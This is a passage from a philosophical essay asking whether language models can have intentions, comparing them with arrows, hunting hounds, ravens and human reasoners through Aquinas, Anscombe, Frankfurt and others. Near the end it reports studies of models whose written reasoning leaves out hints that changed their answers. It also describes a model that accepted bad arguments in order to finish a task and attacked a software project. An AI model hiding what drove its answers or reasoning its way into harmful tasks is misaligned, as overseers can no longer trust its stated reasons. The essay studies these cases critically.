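Functionalists reply that wanting water and wanting H₂O have different effects, provided we look at more than one situation. A woman who wants water but has never heard of H₂O will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O". In the same way, the "timid hare" line is some evidence of what the "rabbit" state is about, and we can use that evidence without knowing how anything seemed to the model.

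They also point out that people have intentions they aren't conscious of. Someone who intends to retire at sixty still intends it while she is asleep. Searle can accept this case, because she could become conscious of her intention by waking up and thinking about it. A harder case is a man who keeps turning up late in order to annoy his brother but sincerely denies it. When the brother starts coming late too, the man comes even later, and when the brother stops minding, he finds another way to annoy him. His behaviour has the flexibility we expect of an intention. Searle can say that the man might still come to recognise his intention, perhaps with a therapist's help. But suppose a small brain injury made this impossible and changed nothing else. He would keep annoying his brother in just as many ways, and it would be odd to say that the injury had removed his intention.

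Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues studied split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They showed instructions to the right half only. One patient was shown the word "walk", got up and began to leave. When asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The half of the brain that controlled his speech hadn't received the instruction, so it apparently made up a reason, much as Claude did for "bread". Functionalists can say that he was intentionally following an instruction that he couldn't report. Searle could answer that the right half may have been conscious on its own.

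These cases make it hard to maintain that every intention must be conscious, or even able to become conscious. They are weaker evidence that a system with no consciousness could have intentions, because the person in each case is conscious of many other things.

### Does the subject have to be able to think "I"?

In *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), Lynne Rudder Baker argues that computers can't act because they can't form intentions. On her account, forming intentions requires self-consciousness. Anything that intends must have a first-person perspective, which means that it can think of itself as itself and not just under a name or description, and Baker argues that computers have no such perspective.

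The second step depends on intentions being about what *I* will do. John Perry's story of a shopper shows why a description can't replace the "I". Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about it. Eventually he realises that the bag is in his own trolley. He already believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stops and deals with the bag only when he thinks "*I* am making a mess". Like Perry before he realised this, a program could have plenty of information about "Claude" without identifying Claude as itself.

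A functionalist can reply that the information took on a new role for Perry. It had been guiding his search for someone else, and now it controlled what he did with his own trolley. A model could have states with that new role. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, each of five chat models was more certain of the next word when reading its own text than when reading another model's, even when all of them were writing as pirates. The effect was absent in the smallest models they tested and in models with only pretraining. This suggests that later training gives larger models some way of treating their own text differently. But familiarity alone could explain the effect, as when a novelist finds her own old drafts easy to read, and the effect is much less than thinking "I am writing this".

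Anscombe held that "I" doesn't refer to anything. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that we can't understand her account of action in *Intention* without this claim. If that is right, a model wouldn't need to find an inner self to attach its intentions to. We would look for the first person in how the model knows what it is doing, so the question is again whether that knowledge guides its writing.

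Sebastian Rödl and Matthew Boyle think that self-knowledge is even more closely tied to intention. Rödl argues in *Self-Consciousness* (2007) that acting intentionally is itself a way of thinking of oneself as acting. Boyle argues that a rational being who intends something thereby knows, at least implicitly, that she intends it. Neither thinks that a person first has an intention and then detects it with an inner sense.

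If Rödl and Boyle are right, experiments on introspection look for the wrong thing. Lindsey tests whether a second state picks up what the first one contains, and Singh and colleagues require the model to represent that first state as its own. On Rödl and Boyle's view, a model could pass both tests and still have only a good instrument for measuring itself. A doctor with a scanner might detect my intentions very accurately, but that wouldn't make them hers. A model's failure to detect an injected pattern also needn't count against it, since people can't detect patterns in their neurons either.

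The functionalist's best reply is that requiring self-knowledge would rule out too many things we already count as intentions. A one-year-old who lifts a cushion to get at a toy seems to intend to get it, long before she can think of herself as having intentions, and many animals do much the same. Boyle can answer that a young child has simpler aims, and that learning to give reasons changes what intending is for her instead of adding a new skill. But this answer concedes that simpler aims exist, and a language model might have them without knowing what it was doing.

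## Intention without a rational will

Around 1270, Thomas Aquinas asked whether creatures without reason can have aims of this simpler kind. In an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals*, he answered that they intend in one sense but not in another.

### The arrow, the hound and the hunter

For Aquinas, to intend is to tend towards something, which can happen in two ways. In the first, a thing tends towards an end because something else moves it, as an arrow tends towards the target because an archer shot it. Aquinas thinks that nature intends its ends in this way because God moves it, and that animals do too because instinct moves them. In the second, to intend is to direct a movement to an end, whether the movement is one's own or something else's. Aquinas says that only reason can do this, and that this is intending "properly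 and principally". An animal looking for food is moved by wanting the food, and doesn't think that it can get the food by moving in this way.

Aquinas thinks an animal, unlike an arrow, can act voluntarily, though only imperfectly. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, he calls an act voluntary if it comes from within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. A dog that runs to meat it smells meets both conditions. But its knowledge is imperfect, because it knows the meat without knowing it "under the aspect of end" or understanding how running relates to getting it. The dog runs without deliberating, as a person could, about whether and how to get the meat. Aquinas therefore holds that its action doesn't deserve praise or blame.

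| | What moves it | What it knows of the end | How it intends the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | The archer | Nothing | Only as something that another moves |
| Hound | Its own appetite, which nature gave it | The stag, but not as an end | As something that instinct moves |
| Hunter | Her own will | The stag as an end, and how to reach it | Properly |

The hardest case for Aquinas is a hound that seems to reason. In *Question 13. Choice*, a hound follows a stag to a crossroads. It sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies to its target as if it could reason, and a clock also moves in an orderly way, but the reasoning was done by the archer or the clockmaker. He thinks the hound's good sense likewise comes from God, who gave the hound its nature.

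The reply would still work if we replaced God with natural selection. Orderly behaviour needs an explanation, but the explanation may lie in whatever produced the animal. However, a sceptic could say the same about a person who took the third road, so Aquinas needs a way to tell the two cases apart. He says that animals that share a nature "invariably act in the same way", because appetite fixes each of them on one particular thing. This is mostly wrong about animals, since individual dogs, crows and apes differ in what they learn and in how they solve the same problem, but it is still a useful idea about what to look for.

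### What a rational will adds

Suppose the hunter is tracking the same stag. She knows that catching it is her purpose, so she can tell whether a detour is worthwhile and when the hunt is over. She can also compare following the tracks with waiting by the river, and pick one for a reason. Aquinas holds that every choice requires such a comparison first. She can also give up the hunt, because reason can find something good and something lacking in any particular end. She can see the stag as a week's food or as too much trouble, and her will can pursue it or not.

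Aquinas doesn't require that people be able to reject every end, since he thinks nobody can help wanting to be happy. Some ends are also fixed within a role. A physician, as a physician, doesn't choose whether to aim at health, because she starts from that aim when she chooses treatments. Health becomes a matter of choice only for someone considering what it is good for. A language model that couldn't give up its most basic aims would therefore be like us in that respect. Being unable to ever set aside one aim for the sake of another would be a more serious problem.

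In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being has a will, which he defines as the capacity to act according to the *representation* of laws, or principles. A river flows according to the laws of physics without having any idea of them, while someone who hands in a lost wallet because she thinks people should return what isn't theirs is acting on her idea of a law. By this standard, a model that training had made reliably honest could still lack a will, because its behavior might fit a principle of honesty without the model acting on any idea of that principle.

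### Cats, spiders and single cells

Anscombe emphasizes reasons and practical knowledge, but she doesn't restrict intention to people. In *Intention*, she points out that we naturally ask why a cat is crouching and slinking, and answer that it is stalking a bird, even though the cat can't express an intention or any knowledge of what it is doing. She denies only that the stalking *expresses* an intention, and says we might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop. So the cat may have an intention it can't state. A language model presents nearly the opposite problem, because it can easily write "I intend to" whether or not it has an intention.

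In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the movements in that case have a purpose for the spider. According to the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt infers that intention can't explain the contrast between acting and merely moving in people, because the contrast is the same in spiders, and spiders have no intentions.

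If Frankfurt is right, a model could act with a purpose and intend nothing. One objection is that the contrast isn't the same in people and spiders, since their movements might count as actions for different reasons. Another is that spiders may have intentions after all. The lecture *Mind and Reality* raises this possibility, with a review of research on spider cognition as its reading. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, though it isn't obvious that this requires an intention.

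Frankfurt holds that an agent acts when it guides its movements. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism inside her guides the widening and she doesn't. A driver who lets his car coast downhill may be doing nothing, but he still guides the car because he is ready to step in. The "rabbit" state guides the line, but this could be like either case, since the mechanism inside the person also guides her pupils. To say that *the model* guides the line, we would have to find something in the model that can step in to change the state, as the driver can with the car.

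Tyler Burge's examples of action in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) include the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that moves by beating the tiny hairs that cover it. Burge counts the swimming as action because the whole organism does it, it has a function for the organism, and, unlike digestion, it comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour. He doesn't require the paramecium to represent anything. But he doesn't say precisely what makes a capacity central, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against the account.

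In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept for describing human behaviour, and that applying it to all life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every organism. Burge can reply that he explicitly separates primitive agency from psychology. But then finding primitive agency in a language model would be very little evidence that it has intentions.

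### Purposes without plans

Michael Bratman distinguishes agents that act for purposes from agents that also make plans. A cat stalking a bird has a purpose and adjusts when the bird moves, but it doesn't decide today what it will hunt tomorrow. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) argues that the norms of planning apply to us partly because meeting them is part of governing our own lives, both at any one time and over time. A cat that abandons one bird for another hasn't failed to govern its life. If having an intention means being in a state subject to these norms, the cat has purposes but no intentions.

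Other philosophers think that a cat's behaviour can be rational in a thinner sense. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for acting without having concepts of them. The sign of this is that the animal can pursue the same end by different means, trying another when one fails. Stephen Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. A cat that goes round a fence to cut off a bird might be acting in the first way, and the hunter who decides to wait by the river is acting in the second. This is close to Aquinas's distinction between knowing an end and knowing it as an end, but it allows the first kind of action to be intelligent.

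### Do ravens plan?

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested whether ravens prepare for future events. They taught five ravens to get food out of a box with a stone tool. Later they showed the ravens the box with no tool available, then took the box away. An hour after that, they offered each raven a tray that held the tool and several useless objects, and 15 minutes later they brought back the box. The ravens opened it with the tool 86% of the time. In another version, the ravens had to keep a token that they could later exchange for food, and they succeeded 78% of the time. The ravens could also prepare for a box that came back after 17 hours.

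Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had repeatedly got food with the tool during training, so the birds might have picked it because they had come to value it, without thinking about the box. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated an animal that only learns to associate actions and objects with rewards. It learns to value opening the box because that yields food, then to value having the tool because that leads to opening the box, and so it picks up the tool. The simulation reproduced the main patterns in the raven results and in an earlier study in which bonobos and orangutans saved tools for later. Lind concluded that researchers can't rule out association as a complete explanation of either study's results.

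An experiment on western scrub-jays by Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) is harder to explain in this way. On some mornings the jays woke in a room where they got breakfast, and on others in a room where they didn't. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them nuts that they could store in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast. They had never been rewarded for storing nuts there, so such rewards can't explain the choice. But Suddendorf and Michael Corballis pointed out that jays might tend to store food in places where they have gone hungry, which wouldn't require them to foresee the next morning.

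Lind's simulation uses a simple form of the kind of learning that shapes language models in reinforcement learning. Whether ravens or models really plan depends on the process that training left behind, so concluding from this similarity that neither does would repeat the redescription fallacy. The evidence about that process is better for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for ravens, because Anthropic's researchers removed the model's representation of "rabbit" and saw the earlier words change, while nobody can remove a raven's representation of the box. The case for ravens is stronger in another respect, since nobody doubts that they want the food.

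### Is a language model like an arrow?

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that draws on Aquinas, describes AI systems in terms close to his example of an arrow directed by an archer. The systems may follow paths that people can't reconstruct, but they "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

But people can intend to do what someone else has asked, so taking a goal from others doesn't make an agent like an arrow, which contributes nothing to how it reaches the target and can't correct its course if the wind changes. When a user asks for a couplet about a carrot, the model adds a rabbit and a comparison that the user didn't ask for. It is also doubtful that people assign all the goals. One of the CoinRun programs learned to head for the end of the level, a goal nobody had assigned it.

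A secular version of the arrow comparison might work better. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes dung beetles, which leave the dung pile on a set course and keep to it over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. On the view it describes, the beetle persists because a larger structure outside it, the pattern of polarised light in the sky, directs it. A prompt could likewise direct everything a model does in a conversation. But the sky directs the beetle only because the beetle has a mechanism for steering by it, so outside direction doesn't exclude internal control. Unlike the beetle, a model also steers partly by something it produced, its own earlier text.

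Designers and users can also give a purpose to something that has none of its own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses the examples of a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees and a printer that reports a low cartridge. Neither device intends anything, but people designed both to state truths, and both do so when they work. A chatbot's deployment function is a purpose of this kind, and it doesn't settle whether the chatbot also has a purpose of its own.

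Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, before the Vatican published its note, rejected the idea behind it that purposes which come from a maker belong only to the maker. He argued that such purposes can become as real as any others. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines someone who hibernates in a capsule in order to live until the twenty-fifth century, and who builds a robot to protect it. The robot can find energy, avoid dangers and deal with situations its owner can't foresee. All its purposes derive from his wish to survive, though after a few centuries it may have projects he never thought of. Dennett says that we have the same relation to our genes as the robot has to its owner, so if the robot's purposes aren't its own because something else built it to serve an end, ours aren't our own either.

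Someone who agrees with the Vatican could reply that the robot got its purposes from a person who really had them, while our genes had none to give us. But this reply helps Dennett, because it concedes that purposes can arise from a process that has none. If so, it is hard to see why having a maker with purposes should stop a system from acquiring its own. A believer could also answer that people's purposes come from God, but Aquinas thinks that God moves people as well as arrows, and that people still intend in the proper sense. On either view, we have to look at what the system does with its end, whoever supplied it.

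### Is it like an animal?

The comparison with an animal works best for AI agents. A coding agent that tries another repair when a test fails is doing what Hurley describes. The evidence from the couplet is weaker, because researchers haven't yet put an obstacle in the model's way.

Aquinas's description of the dog fits the "rabbit" state fairly well, because something in the network represents the end and immediately moves the writing towards it. No experiment has found a state that represents the *relation* between "like a" and "rabbit", rather than just making "like a" more likely. Researchers could look for one with a poem in which "like a" would lead away from the rhyme. If the "rabbit" state still promoted "like a" there, its effect would be habitual. If it promoted other words because they led to the rhyme, the network would be responding to how means and end are related, which is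 at least part of what Aquinas thinks the dog lacks.

In another way, a language model is more like a person than like an animal. Nobody can persuade a cat to pursue an arbitrary end, but a model can pursue almost any end that someone describes to it. By Aquinas's own test, this variety is a sign of reason. However, the model doesn't choose among these ends when it takes up whatever the prompt describes, just as an alarm clock that can ring at any minute doesn't choose when to ring.

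### Is it like a reasoner?

When a model reasons in writing, it can state an end, list several means and give a reason for preferring one. The text then contains the thought Aquinas thinks the hound lacks, that a certain movement will achieve the end. But the stated reason may have had no effect on what the model did.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. In the other cases, the model's stated reasons left out one of the causes of its answer.

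People do this too. A hint that gives away the answer is also a special case, because a model can use it without writing anything down. On a long calculation or a complicated repair, later steps often depend on what the model wrote earlier. The experiment therefore shows only that we can't assume a model's written reasons are the ones it acted on, not that they have no effect. The motivated reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 is another reason for caution. If the model accepted bad arguments because they allowed it to finish its task, it was reasoning in order to finish when it should have been judging whether the task was right to do.

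Models can also reject an end that a user gives them, such as when they refuse a dangerous request. That looks like the hunter's ability to go home, but it might be more like a sheepdog's training not to bite. The difference should appear when the reasons change. A model that refuses because of the harm should refuse less when the harm disappears and more when it grows, even if nobody has mentioned a rule. Mythos 5 failed a test of this kind when researchers replayed its attack on the software project. Claude Opus 5 did better in the simulated scenarios. Its reasoning about harm is what we would expect if it were rejecting the end for a reason, but its written reasons need to be checked like any others.

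### Does anything have to be at stake?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that animals have purposes and machines only serve them, because a living thing has to keep acting to stay alive. How things turn out matters to an animal, which dies if it fails to find food. Nothing comparable happens to a language model when its couplet doesn't rhyme.

People can intend to do things that don't help them survive, such as going on hunger strike or finishing a crossword. A defender of Jonas can reply that these people are still living things with needs, and that only such beings can have intentions at all. A test case is a woman whom doctors can keep alive indefinitely whatever she does, and who no longer minds whether she lives. If she decides to do a crossword and looks up a word she can't get, she surely intends to finish the crossword.

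Suppose we also add the missing stake, so that a company will delete a model if too few of its couplets rhyme. The same "rabbit" state would form at the line break and have the same effect on the words before the rhyme. If that state wasn't an intention before, a threat about which the model has no information can't have made it one. Jonas might answer that the company has added the threat from outside, whereas an organism continually rebuilds itself through its own activity. That difference is real, but it seems to explain why failure is *bad for* an animal, and hence why an animal has interests. An intention needs a standard by which it succeeds or fails, and it can fail by that standard without harming anyone.

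The survival condition may still be right about where ends come from. A hungry cat hunts without being told to, and it will hunt again tomorrow. Most language models do nothing until someone writes to them. This makes it harder to say that a model has ends of its own between tasks, but it could still have an intention while it works on one.

### A sharp line or a matter of degree?

The Vatican also argues in its note that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and the will, while researchers count a machine as intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. It also quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities but that human beings can decide in their hearts. Francis thus allows machines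 a kind of choice, which Aquinas denied to clocks and hounds.

Much of the note concerns responsibility. According to the note, only a human being is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. This doesn't settle whether models have intentions, because a three-year-old who hides a biscuit behind her back intends to hide it, though we don't hold her fully responsible. The objection to judging machines by their responses is a good one against the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, but it has less force against the planning experiments, which investigate how the network produces its responses.

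In *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*, published by AI and Faith, Mark Graves, a computer scientist with a degree in theology, criticises the Vatican's note. He agrees that human and artificial intelligence differ, but thinks the Vatican wrongly treats AI as a tool when it is developing forms of agency. He argues that hardware, software and dealings with people give AI a kind of non-biological embodiment. He also points to what AI can do, such as passing bar exams. The Vatican could accept all these achievements, because it denies that performing tasks is enough for thinking. The argument about embodiment is more of a challenge, because the Vatican would need to explain why a will requires a living body in particular.

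The philosopher who discusses the thermostat in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that acting on purpose, like being tall, has no sharp boundary. No exact height separates tall men from the rest, yet some men are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. His Labrador, Zoe, stands by her dish at suppertime to remind him to feed her, and he has no doubt that she does it intentionally. In his view, creatures that can represent themselves and the future can have more articulate intentions, but evolution could have led from intentions like Zoe's to these without a sudden break.

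This is convincing about dogs, and it explains why people find it so hard to say where intention begins. But height is a single measurement, while intention is made up of several abilities. In animals these tend to develop together, so we can often say that one creature has more or less intention than another. A language model can compare means in more detail than any dog could follow, yet it may take its ends from whoever wrote last, whereas Zoe wants her supper without being told. There may therefore be no point between the dog and the person at which to place the model.
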